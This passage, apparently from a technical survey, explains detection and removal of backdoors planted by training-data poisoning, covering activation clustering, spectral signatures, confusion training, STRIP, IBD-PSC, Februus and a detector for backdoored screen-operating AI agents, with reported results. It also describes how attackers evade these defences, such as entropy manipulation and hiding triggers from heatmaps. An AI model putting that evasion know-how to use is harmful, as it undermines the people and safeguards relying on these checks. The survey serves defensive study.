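With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and honest. Clustering the raw pixels was right for only 58.61%, while calling every example honest would have been right about 90% of the time. When a third of each class was poisoned, clustering raw pixels was 90.8% accurate, still well behind clustering activations. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs with 15% and 33% poison, or on the film reviews with 10%.

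Activation clustering can separate poisoned from clean examples even when a class has natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s, to test whether clustering would split the class by digit and leave the poison mixed in. Accuracy was still 99.9%. Clustering was 100% accurate on the warning signs, the class on which the silhouette score failed, so the error there came only from the silhouette test.

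One explanation is that training forces a model to distinguish between classes but not within them. The model had to learn how 4s differ from 7s, and an altered 4 still produces activations close to those of other 4s. But it didn't have to learn how 7s differ from 8s once both had the same label. This suggests that the method depends on poisoned examples resembling their original class more than the target class. Some later attacks deliberately make the activations of poisoned examples overlap with those of clean examples in the target class.

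Correcting the labels of the poisoned examples repairs the model faster than deleting them and retraining from scratch. On digits with 33% poison, continued training on the relabelled examples took 14 passes, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. The error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–36%, depending on the class, to at most 1.6%.

IBM included the method in its open-source security library. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the library can also assess clusters by how far apart and how compact they are.

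### When poisoned examples are rare

All of these tests used classes that were roughly 10% to 33% poisoned, but many attacks succeed with less. Later papers tend to give the poisoned share of the whole training set, which can be much smaller than the share of the target class. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. Poisoning 1% of the set and labelling every poisoned image as one class adds 500 images to that class's 5,000, making it about 9% poisoned. In CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images among 100 classes, 500 poisoned images would make up half of the target class, so a test that flags the smaller cluster would not work.

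*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that activation clustering found almost none of the poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In a ten-class dataset, that rate would be about 5% of one class, half the lowest share that Chen and colleagues tried.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, ran a broader evaluation on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each attack, they poisoned close to the smallest share of the training data at which the attack still worked well. Activation clustering found more than 80% of the poisoned examples in ten of 20 combinations of attack and dataset, and none in nine. In the remaining case it averaged 65.6% over three runs with a standard deviation of 46.4, about what two runs that found nearly everything and one that found nothing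 would produce. This all-or-nothing pattern may come from the second test, because the defender keeps every example in a class that passes as clean, however well 2-means separated them.

The poisoned share can't be the only problem. In tests on models that write program code, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports a best F1 score of 0.40 out of 1, even with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), the smaller cluster was at least ten times larger than the poisoned share, and usually less than 5% of it was poisoned, so 2-means had divided the code by some other property. Chen and colleagues did most of their experiments on handwritten digits, which are unusually uniform within a class.

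### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the same separation without forming clusters. They also train on the suspect data and record the activations of a late layer for each class. They subtract the class average and find the direction v in which the activations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the centred data. If the poisoned examples lie far from the rest, they stretch the data towards themselves, so v should point roughly at them. Each example i with activations R(i) then receives an outlier score:

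score(i) = ((R(i) − average) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class and trains again. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many poisoned examples a class could contain. If that estimate is 500 for CIFAR-10, the defender deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned if the attacker chose a single class. The defender loses many clean images but doesn't have to decide whether a class is poisoned.

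Tran and colleagues also show why a small share is difficult. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average activations of honest and poisoned examples, σ² a bound on the variance of each group in any direction, and ε the poisoned share of the class. Their method is guaranteed to separate the groups if:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The averages must be at least 7.7σ apart at a poison share of 10%, and at least 24.5σ apart at 1%. The required distance grows as poison becomes rarer because a few points have little influence on the direction of greatest variation. The method may work with smaller gaps, since the researchers did not try to find the best constant.

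On CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images, removing suspected images and retraining brought the attack success rate, the share of triggered images classified as the target class, to within one percentage point of a clean model's rate. In the worst case in the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after removal, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets.

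### SPECTRE

Clean examples also vary, often more in some other direction than in the one that separates them from the poisoned examples. Images in a bird class might vary most in background colour, for example, and v would then follow the background. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) removes this natural variation before looking for outliers.

They first compress the activations to their main directions. They then estimate the average μ and covariance Σ of the honest examples with a robust method, one that a minority of corrupted points can't greatly distort. The covariance describes how much the data vary in every direction. The next step, called whitening, rescales each compressed record h:

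h′ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Clean examples now vary about equally in all directions, so a group of poisoned examples stands out even in a direction that had little variation before. The final score balances an example's overall distance from the centre against its distance along the direction of greatest variation, because either measure alone missed some attacks. SPECTRE treats the class with the highest average score as the target class.

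Hayase and colleagues compared three filters on an attack whose poisoned images keep plausible labels, with 5,000 clean images in the target class. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had poisoned. For the clustering filter, they used a simplified 2-means version, gave it the identity of the poisoned cluster, and removed images from that cluster at random.

| Poisoned images | Attack success with no defence | Found by clustering | Found by spectral signatures | Found by SPECTRE |
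|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93.2% | 140 | 250 | 250 |
| 125 | 84.3% | 17 | 1 | 125 |
| 62 | 85.6% | 5 | 0 | 62 |

Spectral signatures went from finding every poisoned image to almost none when the number of poisoned images halved, although the attack remained effective. In another test, with a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time without a defence and 83.4% after spectral signatures removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to zero. Much of its advantage comes from robust estimation. It found 124 of the 125 poisoned images, but only 51 when the researchers used the ordinary covariance and none when they skipped whitening.

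The clustering filter did badly against a one-pixel trigger even when the attacker added 500 images, or 10% of the clean class. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time after retraining. Chen and colleagues had near-perfect results on digits with the same 10% share, so the filter working on a simple dataset doesn't guarantee that it will work at that share elsewhere.

SPECTRE's own results didn't carry over well to new data either. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it found more than 80% of poisoned examples for 10 of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, it did so for only four of nine attacks and found no poisoned examples for four of the other five.

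### Confusion training

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all train a model normally and rely on the poison leaving a detectable trace. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, control over training. This first model only has to respond differently to poisoned and clean examples, so it doesn't need to be accurate.

Confusion training starts with a model trained normally on the suspect data and then deliberately ruins its ability to recognise ordinary content. Each further step combines a batch of suspect data with a batch of trusted clean images, to which the defender assigns random wrong labels:

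loss = [loss(suspect batch, given labels) + (λ − 1) · loss(clean batch, wrong labels)] / λ

A large λ gives the wrong labels most of the weight. The defender draws new wrong labels at every step, so the model can't memorise them and loses the connection between a stop sign's appearance and the label "stop". The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the rule that a yellow sticker means "speed limit". Finally, the defender flags the training examples whose given labels the model still predicts.

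In practice, the defender repeats this over several rounds, each time dropping the suspect examples with the highest loss. These are mostly clean, so the proportion of poisoned examples in the remaining data grows and the model learns the backdoor more strongly. As in activation clustering, the defender tries to identify the target class first, to avoid deleting clean examples from other classes.

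Activation clustering found no poisoned examples in nine of 20 tests. Across the same 20 tests, confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean ones. Attacks on models retrained on the filtered data succeeded less than 4% of the time. Qi and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 from 10% down to 0.1%, or 50 images. Detection stayed near 100% for most attacks and dropped slightly at 0.1% for two attacks designed to hide poisoned examples among clean ones. The type of network affected detection more than the poisoned share did. Confusion training was stable with two of the four types tested but often failed with the other two, which are harder to train.

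### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also begins by making the backdoor stronger. Models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss and trains the model to do badly on the other half, which further raises the loss on clean examples. After repeated rounds, the model has learned mainly the backdoor and serves as a reference for filtering the full dataset. Training on the remaining examples can then produce a clean model.

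Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, go back to ordinary training and deal with natural variation one example at a time. For each training image, they look for the mixture of trusted images from the same class whose activations best match it. With h for the image's activations and hⱼ for those of trusted image j, the part that the mixture can't explain is:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, where every αⱼ ≥ 0 and the αⱼ add up to 1

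An unusual but clean image may also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for remainders that point in the same direction across many images in a class, as a shared trigger would cause. It selects classes in which this common shift is exceptionally strong and flags the images that lie furthest along it.

With 30 trusted images per class, SCR found an average of at least 99.7% of poisoned examples on each of three image datasets, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. It flagged no class in the unpoisoned versions of the datasets. As in 2018, a second test is still needed, here to select suspicious classes before filtering. When Yang and colleagues applied the filter to every class, it flagged between 47% and 63% of clean examples. Like the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, the selection step compares classes with one another, so a dataset with many target classes could defeat it.

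The same experiments included eight earlier detectors, and each missed more than a fifth of the poison for at least one attack on every dataset. Again, a detector that failed usually missed nearly all the poison. FLARE, a 2025 method that combines activations from several layers, found at least 88% of the poison in five CIFAR-10 attacks and no more than 7% in the other seven, so its average of 41% is far from its result on any single attack. PSBD, also from 2025, measures how predictions shift when the defender randomly switches off some of the network's units. It found at least 90% of the poison in nine of the 12 attacks, but also flagged about 20% of clean images on average.

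Confusion training did worse here than in its original tests. It missed every poisoned example in two CIFAR-10 attacks and three CIFAR-100 attacks. It had only 300 trusted CIFAR-10 images instead of the usual 2,000, but Qi and colleagues had found that using 250 mainly increased false alarms. The smaller set therefore probably doesn't explain why it missed every poisoned example.

After filtering with SCR and retraining, Yang and colleagues measured average attack success rates below 1%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but SCR also removed some clean examples from the target class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% after removing exactly the poisoned images. The gap was 3.6 points on CIFAR-100.

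Classes in real datasets are often less balanced than in these benchmarks. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector with mathematical guarantees, reports that class imbalance lets attacks succeed with less poisoned data and makes existing detectors less accurate. Datasets that pair images with text need other filters. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that found at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 such datasets, while three earlier filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%.

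## How does STRIP recognise a triggered input at run time?

STRIP checks each input as it arrives, and a buyer can use it without having seen the training data. It makes several copies of the input, each heavily altered in a different way, and measures how confident the model's predictions are. Confidence usually drops when a clean picture is altered this way, but a picture with a trigger is still classified as the target class with high confidence.

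### Blending the input with other pictures

Suppose a camera sends a picture x to a classifier. STRIP makes N copies of x and blends each with a different picture drawn at random from a held-out set of clean images, like laying one transparent photograph over another. The held-out images don't need labels. The classifier returns a list of probabilities for each blend. If yᵢ is the probability of class i, the Shannon entropy of blend n is:

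Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, at 3.32 for a ten-class model. STRIP averages it over the blends and flags x if the result is at or below a set boundary:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. When they blended it with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit varied from blend to blend. When they added a small white square, the trigger for "7", before blending, the model predicted 7 every time. During training the square had appeared on many different digits, always with the label 7, so the model learned to ignore the rest of the picture. Blending changes the rest of the picture but leaves the square visible, so the prediction stays constant. STRIP uses this constancy to recognise triggers that work on any input. The same reasoning doesn't apply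 to a source-specific trigger, which depends partly on the rest of the picture.

The formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend. This example suggests a different measure, how often the label changes between blends. High uncertainty and frequent label changes usually occur together, because a mixture of an 8 and a 3 is ambiguous. But if a model gave every blend a different label with complete confidence, the score would be zero and STRIP would flag a clean input.

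### Setting the boundary without a triggered input

The defender has no triggered inputs to learn from and has to set the boundary using clean ones. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean inputs follow a normal distribution. The defender measures their mean and standard deviation, then chooses a false rejection rate. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small everyday images, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30:

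0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

The published boundary is 0.28, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. A model that split its probability evenly between two classes would produce an entropy near 1, which is plausible for a blend of two pictures. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered inputs was below 0.00000001.

The table gives the results at a false rejection rate of 1%, with 100 blends per input.

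| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean entropy | Standard deviation | Boundary | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits, image-sized heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| German traffic signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

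Gao and colleagues report an overall false acceptance rate below 1%, which is correct as an average. They also write that a 1% false rejection rate always keeps false acceptance under 1%, but this is not true for the square trigger, where the defender would have to reject 3% of clean digits to get below 1%. The reported false acceptance rates of zero are also uncertain, because with no misses in 2,000 triggered inputs, the true rate could still be around 0.15%.

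The square was hard to detect partly because the digit network was small. Replacing it with an eight-layer network reduced false acceptance to 0% at the same false rejection rate. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered inputs with a shallow network and none with a deeper one. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the trigger more strongly and are more sensitive to blending when the input is clean. Some of the misses were harmless, since only four of ten triggered images that STRIP passed with the shallow network were still classified as the target class.

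### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a system classifies a million inputs and 1 in 10,000 carries a trigger. That makes 100 triggered inputs and 999,900 clean ones. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP flags 9,999 of the clean inputs. Even if it also catches all 100 triggered inputs, 99% of its alarms are false:

9,999 / (9,999 + 100) ≈ 0.99

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. In the CIFAR-10 example, the boundary calculated from the normal distribution reaches zero at a false rejection rate of about 0.06%. At lower rates the boundary would be negative and therefore unusable, because entropy is never negative. The defender could instead set the boundary using the lowest entropy scores from clean images, but would need tens of thousands of images to estimate a rate of one in 10,000.

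A much lower boundary might have worked for that CIFAR-10 model, because the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean inputs was 0.029, millions of times higher than that of any triggered input. But the defender can't see this gap without triggered inputs, and the small digit network didn't have one.

### Speed, large triggers and many triggers

STRIP has to classify several blends of every input, which adds a delay. On a traffic-sign network, ten blends were enough to separate all the clean and triggered inputs tested. STRIP added 6.125 milliseconds, 0.1 to make the blends and 6.025 to classify them. An ordinary classification takes 4.63 milliseconds, so running the check afterwards makes the total time about 2.3 times as long. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 17 centimetres in the extra time. Running the blends in parallel with the original input would shorten the delay. The defender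 can choose the number of blends, N, by increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean inputs' entropies levels off.

Trigger size affects STRIP much less than it affects Neural Cleanse or SentiNet, another run-time detector. Gao and colleagues laid a 70% transparent cartoon cat over entire CIFAR-10 images, and the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time. Triggered images had entropies of at most 0.0024 and clean ones at least 0.0035, so a threshold between those values would have separated the test images without error. The gap is narrow, though, and new clean images could fall below the threshold.

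They also tested a smaller trigger at 50% to 90% transparency. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP detected every triggered image up to 80% transparency and missed 0.1% of them at 90%, where the trigger is almost invisible.

STRIP still detects triggers when many classes are infected at once, because it doesn't compare classes as Neural Cleanse does. With ten triggers leading to ten different CIFAR-10 classes, STRIP's worst false acceptance rate was 0.1%, at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. When all ten triggers led to the same class, the entropies of clean and triggered images didn't overlap.

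### An attacker who knows about STRIP

An attacker who controls training can try to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on blended triggered inputs to match that on blended clean ones. Gao and colleagues tested this attack, called entropy manipulation, on CIFAR-10. The two sets of entropies became too similar for any boundary to separate them. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and clean accuracy was 86.61%, close to that of an ordinary backdoored model.

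According to the STRIP paper, the manipulation also affects clean inputs. Their entropies were always above 3.0, near the maximum for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who measured these entropies before using the model would see that something was wrong, without needing a triggered input.

This reply holds only for that version of the attack. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who alters a model while it is running. On handwritten digits, they produced a backdoored model whose entropies for both clean and triggered inputs closely matched those of the original model, so the defender could neither separate the inputs nor notice anything odd about the clean ones. Disguising the entropies in this way made the attack less accurate on clean inputs (97.36%, compared with 99.12% for the same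 attack without the disguise) and less successful on triggered ones (95.16%, compared with 99.97%). A user who tracked accuracy closely might notice the drop, but the entropy check would not reveal it. Costales and colleagues tested the disguise only on digits, so it is unclear how much it would reduce accuracy and attack success on harder tasks.

### SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC

Later detectors still disturb the input or the model but look for a different reaction. Many papers compare them by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers every possible boundary between clean and triggered scores, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the defender can find a good one.

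SCALE-UP brightens the picture instead of blending it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum brightness, and count how often the label stays the same:

score = (brightened copies that keep the original label) / (number of copies)

SCALE-UP brightens an image and checks whether its label changes, since triggered images keep their label more often than clean ones. It needs only labels, whereas STRIP needs probabilities, and it can run without clean data. A second version uses some clean images from each class, 100 in the experiments, to correct for classes whose clean images tend to keep their label when brightened. Guo and colleagues also prove that triggered images keep their label, but the proof applies to a simplified model and to training sets in which poisoned examples become as numerous as clean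 ones, so the experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 on a patch trigger, 0.475 on a warping trigger and 0.498 on a faint trigger that differs from image to image. SCALE-UP without clean data scored 0.971, 0.918 and 0.945 on the same triggers. It slowed classification by only about 5% when the brightened copies ran as one batch.

An attacker who trained against SCALE-UP reduced its AUROC to 0.467, but the defender could disable much of that attack with small random noise. The cap on brightness is a more basic problem. Black and white pixels can't change much, so some clean images keep their label, and a white trigger can disappear into a background that has also turned white.

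TeCo, described in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), looks for images whose labels withstand some kinds of corruption much better than others. It applies 15 kinds, such as noise, blur and compression, each at five levels of severity, and records the level at which each kind first changes the label, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. A clean stop sign tends to lose its label at a similar level for every kind. A triggered one may keep its label under heavy blur but lose it under the mildest noise, because only some corruptions destroy the trigger.

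TeCo also needs only the model's predicted labels, and its AUROC averaged 0.943 over a range of datasets, networks and attacks. However, it may have to classify 75 extra images for each input. It also needs a threshold for separating clean from triggered inputs, and a defender without clean data has to guess it. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly. An attack designed to evade TeCo often weakened itself, but on CIFAR-10 one version lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591 and still succeeded 91.7% of the time. The same attack was much less effective at evading TeCo on two other datasets.

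*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) alters the model rather than the image, so it requires white-box access. It multiplies the learned numbers that batch normalisation layers use to rescale activations by 1.5, starting from the last layer and moving backwards until the model misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. It then makes five altered models, each with one more layer changed than the one before. If their average confidence in the label the original model predicted stays above 0.9, it flags the input. The alteration disrupts ordinary recognition, but the model usually still responds to a trigger.

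Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC scored between 0.972 and 1.000, while STRIP scored between 0.364 and 0.962. When the attacker trained against IBD-PSC, its score stayed at 0.819 or above. Hou and colleagues attribute this to its layer search, which usually selects different layers from those the attacker prepared for.

They also measured false-alarm rates, which look worse than the AUROC figures. Depending on the attack, SCALE-UP flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class. If the target class of a backdoored sign classifier were speed-limit signs, most genuine speed-limit signs could set off an alarm. IBD-PSC flagged 0.6% to 10% of clean images from ordinary classes. It usually did much better than SCALE-UP on the target class too, but flagged 69% of clean target-class images in the warping attack. If 1 input in 10,000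 is triggered, even IBD-PSC's best rate of 0.6% would produce about 60 false alarms for each triggered input.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through the network without altering either. At each layer, it ranks a few clean images by how close their activations are to the input's, and records the rank of the closest image from the predicted class. A stop sign with a trigger that makes the model predict a speed limit should start near other stop signs and move towards speed limit signs in later layers. An input that lies too far from every clean image of the predicted class gets the worst possible rank for that layer. TED++ flags inputs whose sequence of ranks doesn't fit the pattern of clean images.

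With five clean images per class, TED++ averaged 0.967 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.888 for IBD-PSC, 0.768 for SCALE-UP and 0.691 for STRIP. Its main advantage was consistency across attacks. IBD-PSC did better than TED++ on blended and warping triggers. On a source-specific backdoor whose trigger varied with the image, however, IBD-PSC scored 0.485 and TED++ scored 0.998.

STRIP is a baseline in all these papers, and its scores differ greatly between them. The table shows its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against a patch attack, a warping attack and the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger.

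| Tested by | Patch | Warping | Input-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (SCALE-UP) | 0.989 | 0.475 | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues (TeCo) | 0.790 | 0.395 | 0.283 |
| Hou and colleagues (IBD-PSC) | 0.931 | 0.469 | 0.962 |
| Le and colleagues (TED++) | 0.641 | 0.456 | 0.987 |

STRIP fails on warping in all four evaluations, presumably because blending disturbs the trigger as much as the picture. The results differ for the simple patch, the case STRIP was designed for, and conflict completely for the input-aware attack. Liu and colleagues found that the type of network strongly affects STRIP's performance. With a transformer and a different dataset, STRIP scored 0.944 on the input-aware attack. A defender would therefore do better to test STRIP on a model like their own than to rely on any of these figures.

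Outside ordinary image classification, the newer methods aren't always better than STRIP. In tests on speaker recognition, *STEP* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.904 for STRIP, 0.500 for SCALE-UP and 0.228 for TeCo. SCALE-UP works by scaling the input, and scaling a recording doesn't bring out a trigger the way brightening a picture can. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that both STRIP and TeCo were ineffective on models that label every pixel of an image. For models that generate images from text, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes a detector that scales the connections between the text and the image inside the model and checks how the model responds. This detector needs white-box access and a small set of harmless prompts.

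A backdoored AI agent that operates a computer from screenshots could click on whatever the attacker chose. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the user's instruction still controls the agent's next action. The method gives the agent other instructions for the same screen and measures how much its internal state changes. It also blurs parts of the screen to see whether one of them is determining the action instead. A first test that needs little computation clears about 95% of clean steps, so the full check rarely runs and clean steps take only 9–10% longer on average. Suspicious steps go to a person, along with the part of the screen that seems responsible.

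IDEA caught an average of 97.2% of successful attacks across five kinds of trigger. It raised false alarms on 0.6–0.8% of clean steps, or about one in every 140, which adds up because an agent takes many steps. Kou and colleagues claim reliable detection only at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. When they halved the target to 0.5%, average detection fell to 84.4%. In a separate test, STRIP caught 93.7% of attacks with a patch trigger but no more than 16.9% with any other trigger.

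TRIM tries to remove the trigger as well as detect it. The method, described in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), divides a picture into regions, paints over one at a time and checks whether the label changes. It then fills in all the suspicious regions and classifies the repaired picture. TRIM needs no clean data or access to the model's interior, and it reduced attack success to as little as 1.16%. Painting over part of a real stop sign can also change its label, so TRIM leaves large regions alone, on the assumption that they show the main object or the background. A trigger that fills such a region could therefore remain in the picture.

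## How does Februus remove a trigger without rejecting the input?

Februus repairs every incoming image instead of raising an alarm, because a self-driving car can't simply discard its picture of a suspicious stop sign. It must therefore find the trigger when there is one and do little harm to the many images without one.

### Finding the region that decides the label

Februus finds the region to cut with GradCAM, an existing technique for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. A classifier's last image-processing layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a small grid of activations showing where in the picture some learned feature appears. Let aᵢ(k, l) be the activation of map i at grid position (k, l), and let y be the model's score for the predicted class before it converts scores to probabilities. GradCAM gives each map a weight:

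αᵢ = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₗ ∂y / ∂aᵢ(k, l)

Z is the number of positions in the grid, so the weight is an average gradient. It measures how much the score for the predicted class would rise if feature i were slightly stronger. GradCAM then adds up the weighted maps:

heatmap = ReLU(Σᵢ αᵢ · aᵢ)

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence for the predicted class. Suppose one feature map responds to yellow squares and another to red octagons, and the backdoored model labels a stop sign with a yellow square sticker as "speed limit". The yellow-square map gets a large positive weight because yellow squares raise the speed-limit score, and the octagon map probably gets a negative one. The heatmap is then brightest over the sticker. An attacker would find it hard to keep a trigger out of the heatmap if it is strong enough to override everything else in the picture.

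### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) had already used GradCAM to find triggers, but it flags the image instead of repairing it. A heatmap often also covers ordinary content, such as the face next to a trigger. SentiNet therefore divides the image into segments, classifies each one and records the most confident labels other than the predicted one. It then subtracts the heatmaps for those labels from the original heatmap, which leaves a tighter outline around the suspect object.

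SentiNet then pastes the suspect region onto 100 clean test images and counts how many switch to the suspect label. A sticker that makes the model label many unrelated signs as speed limits is probably a trigger. However, a large region can also change labels by covering the object. To check for this, SentiNet pastes random noise in the same shape onto the same images. If the model stays confident with the noise but switches labels with the original region, the region's content must be responsible. SentiNet sets the boundary between normal and suspicious results using only clean images.

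On a backdoored face recogniser, SentiNet caught 99.2% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean images. It was much less accurate on the road-sign network that Gu and colleagues backdoored, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarser heatmaps, which include parts of the picture unrelated to the trigger. SentiNet also detects patches that fool untampered models, so an alarm doesn't prove that a model is backdoored.

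### Cutting and filling

Februus scales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and replaces the region above a threshold with a neutral-coloured box. A lower threshold removes more of the image. Doan and colleagues used 0.5 for Belgian traffic signs, 0.7 for faces and CIFAR-10, and 0.8 for German traffic signs. The defender chooses the threshold once for each task, cutting as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out test images below 2%. This needs no triggered images, but the size of the cut then depends on how much damage the next step can repair rather than on the size of the trigger.

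Leaving the box in the picture would lower accuracy by as much as 10%. Februus fills it using a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces content and others, the discriminators, try to tell it from real images. Februus has two discriminators. The global one sees the whole picture and penalises a patch that doesn't fit the scene. The local one sees only the filled region and penalises blurry or unrealistic detail. The generator's training loss combines their judgements with the difference between the filled region and the original:

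loss = pixel error in the gap + γ · (global penalty + local penalty)

The weight γ balances accuracy against realism. During training, the gaps are grey boxes of random size in random places, because the defender can't know where a trigger will appear. Training needs only ordinary unlabelled images. However, the generator has no access to what a real sticker covers. It can extend the red background of a stop sign convincingly, but if a sticker hid the only digit that distinguishes two speed limits, it could fill in the wrong one.

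### Results on four datasets

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on one backdoored model per dataset, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note and a tattoo on a face. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

| Dataset | Attack success after Februus | Accuracy on clean images, before / after | Accuracy on repaired triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.79% / 90.18% | 90.08% |
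| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.78% / 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.04% / 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 0.00% | 91.86% / 91.79% | 91.78% |

According to the abstract, Februus causes "no loss of performance for sanitized inputs, Trojaned or benign". This is nearly true for triggered images and for faces, but not for clean traffic signs. The error rate on clean German signs rose by about half, from 3.22% to 4.87%, which is roughly 208 more misread signs across the 12,630 test images. Belgian signs show a similar increase. Since almost every sign on the road is clean, this loss of accuracy would matter more in ordinary use than the small differences among triggered images.

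With Februus, the traffic-sign models were more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because GradCAM always highlights a region, even when there is no trigger. Februus removes the sticker from a triggered image, which helps the classifier, but in a clean image it removes whatever identifies the sign and relies on the generator to restore it.

Februus added 6.32 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 29.86 on face recognition, the slowest of the four tasks, using an ordinary desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues compare this with a limit of about 100 milliseconds for self-driving systems. They also describe Februus as about 800 times faster than SentiNet, which by their figures takes 23.3 seconds. Chou and colleagues estimated about 2.5 seconds for SentiNet, assuming an efficient implementation of its slowest step. By that estimate, Februus would be closer to 80 times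 faster, and SentiNet would still exceed the 100-millisecond limit.

### Large, scattered and hidden triggers

Februus has to rebuild more of the image when the trigger is large. When a Post-it note covered 25% of each German traffic-sign image, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after repair, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Accuracy began to fall when the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image. Februus can therefore stop an attack without recovering the right label, so a car may still misread a stop sign and fail to stop. Doan and colleagues point out that people would easily notice a trigger covering a quarter of the image in the physical world.

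Februus handled several smaller triggers better. On the face recogniser, it reduced the success rate of a trigger in separate pieces from 100% to 0.32%, with 91.42% accuracy on the repaired images. When the attacker used different triggers for different target people, which can defeat Neural Cleanse, 0.04% of attacks still succeeded. Februus was less effective against a source-specific backdoor, where 15.24% of attacks still succeeded.

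An attacker who controls training might try to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. Doan and colleagues trained models to do this on Belgian traffic signs. Slight pressure to hide the trigger had little or no effect on Februus. Strong pressure lowered clean accuracy and attack success, and the model's average confidence in its predictions fell below 20%, which a buyer of a sign classifier would almost certainly notice. The researchers acknowledge that these models show evasion is possible, though with drawbacks for the attacker. Their experiments don't rule out a better-designed attack with smaller drawbacks.

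Noise at run time can also misdirect GradCAM's heatmap, but only if it covers the whole image. Chou and colleagues found that changing only the trigger kept the heatmap near it, and that shrinking the heatmap made the attack less successful. When Doan and colleagues added enough noise to the whole image to misdirect the heatmap, the model also stopped responding to the trigger.

### A retest on other networks

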